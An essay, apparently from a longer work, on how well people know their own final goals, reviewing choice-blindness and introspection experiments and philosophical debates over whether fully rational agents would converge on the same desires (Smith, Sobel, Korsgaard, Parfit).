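Leon may be deceiving himself, unlike Claire, who simply believed a bad theory and was glad to learn that she was wrong. He would be deceiving himself if he avoided the figures because he suspected what he would learn from them about his motives, but he might not be avoiding anything. Russell (2017), in *Self-Opacity, Human Agency, and Ethics*, distinguishes self-deception from a more ordinary failure to understand oneself, as when someone thinks she is being deferential but is really gaining control. Russell discusses Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*, in which a wife wonders what would have happened if she and her husband had kept nothing secret from each other, and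 he asks whether they even knew that they were keeping secrets.

### What the signs can show

Leon's friends are judging what he cares about by what he pays attention to. People tend to notice and remember things related to what they care about. But they also think constantly about things they fear, and they may stop noticing what they have every day. One of Arpaly's characters discovers how much she wants to do philosophy only when she ends up somewhere she can't do it.

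Surprising emotions can reveal what people want. Lawlor notes that someone may learn she wanted something from her disappointment at unexpected news. But strong feelings do not show which of two concerns matters more. Bennett describes how Heinrich Himmler, who oversaw the Nazi death camps, suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to an inner conflict, yet kept the killing going. Weak feelings can mislead too. A borrower may feel nothing on finding a slightly lower interest rate, even if it saves her far more than the value of a cheque that would delight her.

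Sacrifice seems like better evidence because it is hard to fake, but it doesn't show exactly what someone wants. An ultramarathon runner who puts up with years of pain for an occasional win plainly wants something more than comfort, which could be winning, testing himself or impressing his father. People also make sacrifices out of habit, or because they underestimate how much they are giving up. And some people fail to pursue what they want most because they want it so much, like Arpaly's teenager who is tongue-tied around the classmates he most wants to talk to.

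Regret suggests a mistake, but not always a mistake about oneself. For example, David would have regretted getting rich if his investments had kept him awake at night. A lack of regret can be just as informative. Zhu, another of Arpaly's characters, is sure that he wants to keep his mementos from years of playing *Dungeons and Dragons*, but when he loses them, he doesn't miss them. He really wants to have friends.

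Relief may be the least reliable sign of what someone cares about. Katherine may feel at ease after saying that she wants another child, but Lawlor warns that some people will settle for any answer because they hate not knowing. Huck felt "easy, and happy, and light as a feather" as soon as he decided to turn Jim in, but he couldn't do it when the slave hunters gave him the chance.

### Was the goal there before?

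Someone who says she has discovered what she really cares about may have changed instead. To call it a discovery, we need evidence from before she said so. The goal she names now should explain what she did and felt back then better than the goal she named then. If the old goal explains her earlier life well, and something has happened since that could have changed her, she has probably acquired a new goal.

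Arpaly describes Silvester, who has lived without romance for decades and thinks he no longer wants it. Then he unexpectedly falls in love and is intensely happy. Arpaly says that he wanted romance all along and had become used to its absence. But perhaps he had stopped wanting it, and meeting someone made him want it again. His happiness fits both explanations, but his earlier behavior could help decide between them. If he used to leave weddings early or reread old letters, he more likely wanted romance all along, whereas if he enjoyed the weddings and threw the letters away, he more likely changed.

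His own memory isn't enough, because a man in love may easily remember having been lonely, whether or not he was. Diaries and old friends give better evidence. A person can also become wrong about himself by changing without noticing. Debopriya, in another of Arpaly's examples, used to love exciting holidays and still looks for them, though by now he would be happier on a quiet beach.

The same questions apply to Nadia, who felt safe only in the practice room as a child and lost interest in the piano after treatment for anxiety. If she had practised as eagerly on calm days and had been moved by music away from the piano, she probably did love playing, and the treatment changed her. If she practised only when she was frightened, and would have been as happy in any other room she could lock, she probably wanted safety.

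Sometimes no further evidence would settle what a person cared about most. Perhaps Nadia was never calm, so that playing and feeling safe always came together. We could still ask what she would have done if she had to choose between them, but the answer might depend on the circumstances of the choice. She might have given up the piano for a safe home at ten but refused to at fifteen, or chosen differently after a good lesson than after a bad one. If equally fair ways of asking give different answers, and nothing in her past favours one of them, then what she cared about most was under-defined, meaning that incompatible descriptions of it were equally defensible. If her goal were merely hard to find, better evidence would keep pointing to the same answer.

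Katherine may be in this position too. She feels there is already a fact about whether she wants another child, and Lawlor takes that feeling seriously. But someone who had not yet formed a desire might feel the same way. Katherine can also test the idea by living for a while as if she wanted another child, but doing so might make her want one. If it does, she can't be sure that she wanted one before.

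People can be wrong about what they care about even when there is no answer to what they care about most. If Leon would choose his patients in some situations and admiration in others, there may be no answer to which he cares about more. But if he says he doesn't care about admiration at all, he is mistaken.

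## What do experiments show about how well people know their own values?

Leon's friends can't rerun the year he refused the merger to find out what moved him, but psychologists can do something similar with small choices. They set up a situation in which they know what influenced people, or what people chose a minute ago, and then ask them about it. The answers are often wrong, but most of the mistakes aren't about what people value for its own sake.

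### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported small experiments on whether people know why they react as they do. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when they explained their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested that it might have.

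In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising eight such pairs doubled how often they gave the answers the pairs hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying Tide was the best-known brand or their mothers used it.

People also credit influences that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Those who read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib rated the scene no less moving, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Readers of the shorter version predicted that the description would have much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own reactions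 largely from general ideas about what causes such reactions, much as an outsider would.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. A shopper could also be right that something else mattered more to her. Other psychologists thought the conclusion was too gloomy. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1984 that what people say about their thinking is valuable evidence when researchers combine it with other data. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the quarrel over introspection.

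People in these experiments were wrong about why they made their choices. A shopper who took the right-hand stockings was still right that she wanted good stockings. But the result matters for life goals because, as Lawlor argued, people work out what they care about partly by explaining their own conduct. If Leon explains his refusal by asking what would make a charity director refuse, he will conclude that he was protecting his patients, whatever his real motive was.

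People can also misremember their earlier opinions. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment in which Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write tended to shift towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as if they had always held it, while a comparison group remembered accurately. Silvester, who falls in love and says he wanted romance all along, could be making the same mistake.

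### Defending a choice one did not make

Almost thirty years after Nisbett and Wilson's famous article, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that nobody had built a research programme on it. Their group at Lund University in Sweden had started one with a card trick.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and at most 26% if we include those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. They did no better when the two women looked quite different.

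Some people gave reasons that could only apply to the photograph they had not chosen, such as the woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fit their real choice, praising a smile while looking at a solemn face. Independent raters found that people explained false choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

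This is another case of wrong explanation, since nobody can have a true reason for a choice they did not make. The experiment tells us little about values, because the women were strangers and nothing depended on the choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a repetition in which 50 people recruited online compared pairs of answers written by an AI system, a task that developers use to train such systems. They failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps. This study has the same limit, because the participants had never seen the texts and had no reason to care which one won.

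People can also reject what they did choose. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently turned down the face they had wanted when they had reached it by the wrong movement. They seem to have judged what they had chosen by what their hands had done.

### Reversed moral and political opinions

It would be more worrying if people failed to notice changes to their moral opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible, and others rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email. A strip of paper carrying some of the statements then stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing versions with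 the opposite meaning next to the person's original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should not read people's email now appeared to strongly agree that it should.

When the participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one of two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. They caught more reversals when their original rating was stronger, but still missed almost a third when it was at either end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than others.

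Hall and colleagues suggest that people may be more open to changing their minds than they appear. They are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real opinions, since the issues were prominent in Swedish debate, or that the scale failed to capture their opinions, since similar surveys are widely used. Someone who values both privacy and safety can argue sincerely on either side of the surveillance question, and she can know both values perfectly well while being mistaken about which side she took. The experiment therefore shows that her opinion about how to apply her values was unstable, or that she was mistaken about what she had marked, but not that she was wrong about a final goal.

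The Lund group later tested political loyalty during Sweden's 2010 election. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly replaced people's answers to a survey on 12 campaign issues with answers favouring the other side. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp. The researchers counted 48% as willing to consider changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% moved from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other. Among the people the false score did not influence, about half cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

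Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried something similar before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In the street, 56 people caught 40% of the altered answers, and no supporter of either candidate switched. Some said their feelings ruled out the other party, or that the questions hadn't captured what they really believed. Online, 3,106 people finished a version in which the computer moved two answers just past the midpoint for most of them. Those whose answers were moved missed 55% of the changes, but only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of people whose answers were unaltered. That difference could easily be due to chance. Argentine voters were sharply divided at the time, which may explain why they held firmer than the Swedes. In both countries, people could lose track of their views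 on particular policies while many kept their political allegiance, which need not be a final goal but is closer to one than an opinion about petrol tax is.

### Do the changes last?

In these studies the researchers explained the trick at the end of the session, so they could not learn whether the false answers would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. They had 140 people mark on a line how far they agreed with proposals such as moving control of schools from local councils back to the state. A tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other half of the line, and the person went over four answers, including those two, with the experimenter. Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the other half also had to give reasons.

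People did not correct about half of the false answers. When they rated the same proposals again a few minutes later, 73% of their ratings on these questions were on the same side of the midpoint as the false answer. After a week, 41% still were, while 12% of ratings on untouched questions had crossed the midpoint. The immediate shift was larger among people who had given reasons, which suggests they had partly persuaded themselves.

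These percentages overstate how easily opinions change, because people had been less confident about the answers they let stand than about those they corrected. Since the tablet altered answers at random, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with all the untouched ones. By this measure, the false answers shifted opinions modestly, by about 13 points out of 100 at first and about 5 points a week later. In a second experiment with 232 people, the shifts were about 12 and 7 points.

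The result also doesn't clearly show a failure of self-knowledge. Suppose someone favoured state control of schools, argued against it because of the trick, and a week later really opposes it. She was wrong about what she had marked, but she may have been right about her opinion both times, because the trick had changed it. How long such a change lasts may depend on the subject. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) studied swapped faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, and Strandberg and colleagues report that the new preferences had gone after a week.

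### Did people really miss the swaps?

In all of these experiments, a swap counts as missed if the person says nothing about it, but people may notice and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with 64 people at a computer that sometimes showed them the picture they had rejected.

In the first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs, and eight times the computer replaced the picture they chose with the other one. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, looking at a sheet of all the pairs, they correctly identified 84% of the swaps and rarely picked an unswapped pair. Ten people never objected at the time but later identified almost seven of the eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened when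 they saw the wrong picture, as they do in surprise, even when they then explained the choice as if it were theirs.

People who notice a swap and politely go along with it still know what they prefer. This is a serious objection to the strongest claims about choice blindness, but it is weaker for faces like those in the original study. In the second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women and later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils widened at these swaps too, so they may have noticed at the time and then forgotten. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that people at a computer may behave differently from people watching a skilled card trick.

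How the trick works seems to matter. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of altered political answers in an experiment that used a magic trick on paper, and 41% in one that used a computer. The experiments differed in other ways, but part of the reason may be that people expect computers to make errors and don't expect ink to move. Someone who trusts an altered answer on paper is reasoning sensibly, because a mark that looks like your own is good evidence of what you think, even though in this case it is misleading.

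For life goals, the most useful question is whether people notice changes to their answers more often when they care more about the subject. Grassi and colleagues cite one study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own past misconduct. However, when Grassi and colleagues raised the stakes by offering a better chance in a prize draw, it made no detectable difference. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports another negative result. Strong opinions offer some protection, as the park survey found, but a cash prize or a question about oneself is a poor substitute for something a person has cared about for twenty years. Nobody has tested whether people can be misled about a choice like Tom's between the malaria clinic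 and his children.

### Predicting how one will feel

People who know what they chose and why may still be wrong about how they will feel when they get it. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call predictions about one's future feelings affective forecasts, and their work made such forecasts a large field of research. In a 1998 study, they and their colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or refused tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But people who had already been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had received it.

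Researchers dispute the size of such errors. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that many studies had asked people how they would feel about an event, and later asked them how they felt in general. Someone who is sad whenever she thinks about losing her job may be fairly cheerful most of the time. When Levine's group asked about the same feeling both times, people predicted its strength much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that people still overestimate their reactions in studies without this flaw. Another weakness of the tenure study is that it compared one group's predictions with another group's experience.

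Wrongly predicting how you will feel is an error of awareness. If a professor wants tenure only because he thinks he will be miserable without it, the research gives him a reason to worry less about getting it. But if he wants it so that he can finish a book, his later mood does not show whether he was right to want it. Parents who lose a child may recover more than they would have thought possible, but this does not mean they were wrong about how much they loved the child. Treating a bad forecast as a mistaken final goal assumes that people ultimately want only to feel good.

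### Judging which values are someone's real ones

When people say what someone cares about deep down, they may be reporting what they themselves approve of. Newman, Bloom and Knobe tested this in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). They told participants about a person whose behaviour had changed and asked whether the change brought out that person's true self. Participants were more likely to say it did when they thought the person had changed for the better. On politically divisive changes, liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in the behaviour they approved of.

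If there is a mistake here, it is the observer's. We can't tell from these studies what the imagined people cared about, or even whether people have a true self. But the studies give us reason to be careful when someone claims to know another person better than she knows herself. Readers who admire Huck for protecting Jim may be too quick to say that he really cared about this and that his belief in slavery was superficial. Leon's more cynical friends may be making the opposite mistake.

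### Values that stay the same for years

Longer studies count against the idea that people make up their values as they go along, which the experiments on reversed answers might suggest. Strandberg and colleagues cite a large study by Sears and Funk (1990), who found that party allegiance stayed the same over almost four decades, while only a minority of individual attitudes fluctuated. In Strandberg and colleagues' own research, the ratings that experimenters had not altered hardly changed in a week.

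Researchers have found similar stability in broad values. Many use questionnaires developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which ask how important people find things like security, achievement, tradition and the welfare of others. Vecchione and colleagues (2016) followed young Italians from about age 20 to 28, when many people finish their studies, start work and leave home. Their values changed somewhat, but those who cared more than their peers about a value at the start tended to still do so at the end, which suggests that they did not form their values anew each time they were asked.

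This can fit with the choice-blindness results, because a person can care about fairness all her life and have no settled view on who should run the schools. The reversed surveys mostly affected opinions on specific questions like that one, though some of the principles in the park survey were as general as anything in Schwartz's questionnaires. Outside pressure also matters, since people who keep the same values for years in ordinary life might still lose some of them if a record they trusted indicated that they had never held them.

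But stable answers don't prove that people know themselves. Leon would put the welfare of others at the top of Schwartz's list every year even if he lived for admiration. The long studies are good evidence that he has a lasting picture of himself, but weaker evidence that the picture is accurate. None of these studies compares what people say they live for with what they give up when their goals conflict. The stocking study concerns the most trivial choice, but it probably comes closest to Leon's problem because it shows how easily a person can give a sensible and sincere reason that had nothing to do with what she did.

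## Would fully rational people come to want the same things?

Suppose Leon learned what really moved him to refuse the merger, and Mara and Tom came to know themselves equally well. All three would then know their own final goals, but those goals might still differ. Several philosophers have argued that perfect reasoning would remove at least some of the difference. The best-known argument is in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). It builds on Bernard Williams's account of reasoning, though Williams did not expect reasoning to have this effect.

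### From Williams to Smith

Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly from the desires they already have. This deliberation might involve working out how to fit two aims into one week, or deciding which matters more when they can't have both. Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, in a Henry James story, whose family insists he join the army because the men of the family always have. Owen hates everything about military life. If even sound deliberation from what he cares about wouldn't lead him to want to enlist, Williams thinks the family is wrong to say he has a reason to.

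Smith accepts most of Williams's account of sound deliberation, but he thinks Williams gives too much weight to imagination and too little to what Smith calls systematic justification. In this process, people ask whether their desires form a coherent and unified outlook, drop some that don't fit, and acquire others that make sense of the rest. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes a case that fits Smith's view well. Two people want their friends to flourish but have no such desire for strangers. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that would justify this, find none they are willing to defend, and both end up wanting everyone to flourish.

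Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of that person would want them to do it.
2. Fully rational people have no false beliefs and every relevant true belief, and they deliberate correctly, which includes making their desires as coherent and unified as possible.
3. If people would want something only because of the desires they happened to start with, their wanting it is arbitrary and can't justify anything.
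4. So there are reasons only if all fully rational people would end up with the same desires, whatever they wanted at first.
5. Moral argument tends to bring people into agreement, and the best explanation is that they are converging on moral truths that reason alone can reach.
6. So we can have some confidence that fully rational people would converge, and therefore that there are reasons.

Smith (2004) explains in *Ethics and the A Priori* that the fully rational version of a person is an adviser, not a model to copy. A perfectly rational Tom might never lose his temper and so never need to leave the room during an argument, but he would want the real Tom, who does lose his temper, to leave.

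In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revisits *The Moral Problem* after thirty years and explains why the claim that all fully rational people would want the same things can't just be about actual people. If everyone alive wanted only as much pleasure in the world as possible, they would agree completely, but by luck, since there could have been people who all wanted something else.

### Beer, wine and spinach

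Tastes are an obvious problem for this argument. Smith prefers beer, his reader may prefer wine, and neither has made a mistake. Smith replies that preferences are part of a person's circumstances. If he preferred wine, the good wine at the local bar would be a reason for him to go there too. So the beer drinker and the wine drinker can agree on what to want for themselves in any given circumstances, including those in which their tastes are different. Sobel counts this as a clear virtue of Smith's theory, because one of the main attractions of the Humean view had been how easily it handled tastes.

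Perhaps Mara and Tom could agree in the same way. Both might want to stay if they loved a quartet and a hometown, and to go if they did not. But this works only for preferences that people regard as tastes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Gibbard calls the second attitude an ideal. Playing the cello is a taste for Tom if he would happily sell his cello should he ever stop enjoying it, while being a father to his children is an ideal if the thought of one day cheerfully abandoning them appals him.

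Sobel concludes that Smith needs rational people to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and to share all their ideals. People now disagree about both. For example, some want to dress fashionably even in a situation where they would no longer care about fashion, while others think that if they stopped caring, they might as well wear anything.

The fashion example also shows that ideals extend beyond morality. Gibbard calls some ideals existential, meaning that a person chooses them as a way to be without thinking that reason requires the choice. Many life goals are like this. Mara may hold herself to going wherever she is most needed without thinking Tom irrational for living differently. But if all fully rational people converged completely, they would all share her ideal or all lack it, and she would be wrong to think it optional. Since fully rational people have no false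 beliefs, they could then have no existential ideals. Smith wanted to show that reason condemns cruelty, but his view also requires reason to determine whether a person should live for music.

He could avoid this by supposing that rational people treat every preference as a taste and want to satisfy whatever desires they have. Sobel points out that Humeans could accept that kind of agreement, so Smith can't have it in mind. Gibbard would also have to agree to be cruel if he came to enjoy it.

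In *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View* (2024), published alongside Smith's retrospective, Nathan Howard asks what rational advisers would share. If they shared only *de se* desires, which are desires about oneself, different events would satisfy them, as when two people each want the larger slice of cake. If they instead had to want the same events, then if it is desirable that the gymnast Simone Biles win a gold medal, everyone's adviser will want her to win it. But this makes desirability impartial, which conflicts with Smith's belief that people also have reasons that essentially concern themselves. For example, Tom wants his children to do well partly because they are his, and a stranger's adviser can't want it for that reason.

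### Do reasons need everyone's agreement?

Smith thinks that if reasons varied with people's desires, people who argued about reasons would be talking past each other, like people who argue about what is polite while following different codes of etiquette. Sobel replies that people discussing the same person's reasons do have a common subject. If Mara says that Tom has a reason to go abroad and Tom denies it, they disagree about what Tom would want if he deliberated properly. One of them is wrong, as in a disagreement about what red wine does to the body. Humeans can therefore still believe in reasons, though they may have to give up the idea that some reasons apply to every rational being as such.

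Sobel distinguishes two things Smith might mean by saying that arbitrary desires can't justify anything. He might mean that people can't take a desire seriously once they see that they could have been rational without it. This is false, since plenty of sincere Humeans go on acting on such desires. Or he might mean that people are not justified in acting on them, but Humeans deny this, and Smith gives no independent argument for it. Sobel likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla and thinks this preference alone gives him a reason to choose it.

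Taken literally, Smith's view also implies that if rational people did not converge, nobody would have any reason to avoid pain. He could weaken this to the claim that each reason depends only on agreement about that particular desire. Sobel finds this less absurd but still rejects it, because it would mean that a person could benefit from getting the flavour they like yet have no reason to get it.

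Sobel seems right about ice cream, and probably about cellos. Smith's worry is stronger for desires to hurt someone. If a torturer's reasons depend only on what he happens to want, his victim's pain may give him no reason to stop. Sobel shows that people can have reasons without convergence, but he leaves open whether everyone would have reason to be moral.

### What past agreement can show

Smith also needs evidence that rational people would converge. He says we notice moral disputes and overlook how much people agree on, including the judgments built into shared words such as "cruel" and "brave". Disputes that once seemed impossible to resolve have ended partly through argument, and some current ones clearly persist because people reason badly.

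Sobel doubts that this history supports Smith's conclusion. Many of the arguments that produced agreement contained factual and logical errors. Some were addressed to people in no position to object. In other cases the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument, or the listeners had grown up with the same moral education and vocabulary. Someone who calls an act cruel has already condemned it, so people who share the word agree about a good deal before they argue. Rational argument can help such people discover that they agree, but this does not show that it could produce agreement between people who start far apart. Sobel asks for a series of cases in which facts and logic led radically different cultures to converge.

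Religion makes the historical argument even harder to defend. Smith sides with Parfit, who wrote in 1984 that belief in God had prevented the free development of moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics was therefore very young. Parfit may be right that it is too early to give up hope of agreement. But much past moral agreement rested on religious authority, and if that authority distorted people's reasoning, Smith can't use that agreement as evidence of where good reasoning leads.

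The philosopher Richard Joyce raised a more basic objection. A fully rational person's desires are what remains of an actual person's desires after correction, and people's starting desires are too diverse for correction to make them all the same. Hubin imagines one person who wants others to flourish for its own sake and another who wants them to suffer and die for its own sake. He sees no reason why either would change, however long they worked at making their desires coherent. If nobody is like the second person, or if anyone who is also has kinder desires that would eventually outweigh the cruel ones, then the agreement would be due to human nature, which is the kind of luck Smith wanted to exclude.

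Hubin thinks that learning facts can change what people want. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake may try to rid himself of the desire after learning how badly the sports frighten his family. Hubin grants that such changes may make people's desires more alike more often than sceptics suspect. But good reasoning could also make their desires differ more. He imagines wanting a slightly more progressive income tax than someone else. As both of them learn the facts and make their views coherent, one might become a radical egalitarian and the other a defender of free markets, leaving them further apart on tax than when they began.

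Coherence may not even determine what one person would want. Several general aims can make equally good sense of the same desires, just as several theories can fit the same observations. Mara wants to help her patients abroad and also wants to look after her ageing mother. She could unify these desires by aiming to do as much good as possible, which might lead her to move her mother into a care home. Or she could aim to stand by whoever depends on her, which might lead her to fly back every month. If neither aim is more coherent than the other, there is no fact about what her fully rational self would want until something other than reason settles the choice.

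Desires may not need unifying. Hubin imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. He could unify these desires by wanting all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake he would have corrected. Smith could answer that patterns matter more when the desires concern people. We would expect an explanation from someone who wanted to save drowning children only on weekdays. But most of us would expect one because we already think that children matter every day, and Smith can't assume that when he defines good deliberation.

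### Smith's later argument

In 2004 Smith still held that our concept of a reason presupposes convergence, and he allowed that there might be no convergence and so no reasons. Joyce had already similarly concluded that all our moral judgments are mistaken. Twenty years later, Smith said his original attempt to show that anything is desirable had failed.

He explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modeled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both reason superbly, and each studies the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, while Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who wants people to live by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We can't say which of them is the ideal reasoner without knowing whose premises deserve belief. Smith can't define the right premises as those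 that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because his theory defines what is desirable as whatever ideal reasoners converge on. In 1994 he blamed such deadlocks on groupthink and intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not identify either without assuming which conclusion was right.

Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. For some kinds of thing, what the thing is determines what makes a good one. A good parasite, for example, feeds well at its host's expense, whatever we think of parasites. Agents are beings that form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on them, so the best agents are those who can do this most reliably in any circumstances they might face. Agents are less reliable when their later selves want something different and suffer from what they do now, or when other agents get in their way. Smith concludes that ideal agents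 want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and fulfil their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. Having these two desires is part of being ideal, so every possible ideal agent has them. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) turns them into two moral principles that people have to weigh against each other.

This is a much smaller convergence than the one Smith defended in 1994. Once ideal agents have helped others and refrained from interfering with them, they may do whatever they want. Smith says he was wrong to demand that reasons outside morality be free of arbitrariness, which in effect concedes Sobel's points about ice cream and personal ideals. Mara and Tom could both be ideal agents and go on living as they do, as long as Tom does enough for other people.

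The moral part is still open to challenge. A tyrant who can dominate everyone else gets what he wants without their restraint. Smith would say that this success is fragile because it depends on his staying stronger than they are. The tyrant might accept that and keep his slaves anyway, since he cares about his palace and has never cared about being an ideal agent. To persuade him, Smith has to show that falling short of this ideal is a failure of reason, and not merely a failure to meet the standard for a kind of thing, as a tapeworm might fail to be a good parasite. Smith also admits that his argument is very vague about how much help people owe each other, which is most of what Mara and Tom argue about.

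### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), also argues from what it is to be an agent, but she starts from the fact that people value things. When Tom feels like staying late at a rehearsal, he can step back and ask whether that feeling is a reason to stay. He answers by considering who he takes himself to be, perhaps a cellist or a father. Korsgaard calls these self-conceptions practical identities. Tom could give up any one of them, but not all of them, because he would then have no reason to do anything. He needs them because he is human, by which she means a being who reflects and must have reasons to act. So whenever he treats one of his identities as a source of reasons, he treats his own humanity as valuable. And if humanity is what he values, she argues, he must value it in other people too.

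If this argument works, anyone who cares about anything is already committed to a goal that everyone else shares. The main objection is to the last step. Tom might value his own humanity as the source of his reasons without valuing Mara's, which he regards as the source of hers. Korsgaard replies that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. She argues that if a stranger asks me to stop hurting him, I can't hear his words as mere noise, and in understanding them I acknowledge that he has given me a reason. But understanding a reason does not always mean sharing it. A chess player can see why her opponent wants to take her queen without having any reason to let him.

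The argument also has an earlier gap. Tom needs his humanity to value anything, but it doesn't follow that he must value it for its own sake, since he also needs oxygen and doesn't value that for its own sake. G. A. Cohen, in a reply printed with Korsgaard's lectures, imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and feels bound by it just as other people feel bound by morality. Korsgaard says the Mafioso would give up his role if he reflected far enough, but he would have to do so only if her argument from his humanity to everyone else's succeeds. Even if it does, he would learn how he must treat people, not what to live for, because Mara and Tom can respect everyone's humanity equally and still choose different lives.

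### Parfit and Nietzsche

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit predicted that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts that are not about value or reasons, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments, and were free of any distorting influence. He called this the Convergence Claim. It is more modest than Smith's original thesis because it is only about people and allows for a few exceptions.

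Convergence also has a different purpose for Parfit than for Smith. In Smith's theory, convergence makes something desirable. Parfit believes that suffering would be bad whatever anyone thought about it, and he needs convergence as a sign that people can recognise such truths. If others still disagreed with us under ideal conditions, we would have to believe that we could see what they could not. Janaway's *Attitudes to suffering* quotes Parfit's reply to that idea: "How could we be so special?" Parfit ended his first book, in 1984, by saying that high hopes for agreement in ethics were not irrational. According to *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, a review of his later work, he had since become very conscious of how much his colleagues disagreed.

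Even if people came to share the same beliefs, their goals might still differ. Tom could believe that he has more reason to go to the clinic and still not want to. Smith argues that fully rational people would not have this gap, because people whose desires don't match their beliefs about their own reasons are to that extent incoherent. Even then, agreement about morality might not be enough to give people the same goals. Parfit argued that the best forms of three rival moral theories agree about which acts are wrong. Mara and Tom might accept this, conclude that neither of them is acting wrongly, and want the same things they wanted before.

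Parfit's test case is the belief that suffering is in itself bad for the person who suffers. He thinks people already agree about this well enough, and the philosopher who seems to disagree most clearly is Friedrich Nietzsche. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche mocks those who want to abolish suffering and says that the discipline of suffering has produced every enhancement of humanity so far. Parfit replies that Nietzsche contradicts himself, that some of these passages are not sane, and that Nietzsche was trying to believe that everything is good in order to bear his own pain. Parfit's later chapter *Nietzsche's Mountain* (2017) maintains that for most of his life Nietzsche did not really believe that suffering was not bad.

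Janaway thinks Parfit dismisses Nietzsche too quickly. Nietzsche was sane enough when he wrote *Beyond Good and Evil*, and the supposed contradictions are mostly differences between passages written years apart for different purposes. In Janaway's reading, Nietzsche holds that some people grow through suffering, that this growth is an essential part of living well, and that the suffering is more than an unwelcome means to it. People have reason to want suffering they can give meaning to and reason not to want suffering that remains meaningless, so suffering as such has no fixed value.

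The dispute depends partly on which examples we choose. Parfit often mentions the touch of a red-hot iron, and it is hard to believe that anyone would want that for its own sake. Defenders of Nietzsche have pointed to Beethoven struggling to break with traditional harmony, but that is more like difficulty than suffering, and Janaway agrees that it is a poor model for torture or bereavement. Grief may be the best example for Nietzsche's side. A widow might refuse a pill that would end her grief, even if she didn't expect the grief to do her good. Parfit could answer that she wants to go on loving her husband and accepts the pain as part of that. It is also plausible that she wants the grief itself, and no further fact about her seems likely to settle which description is right.

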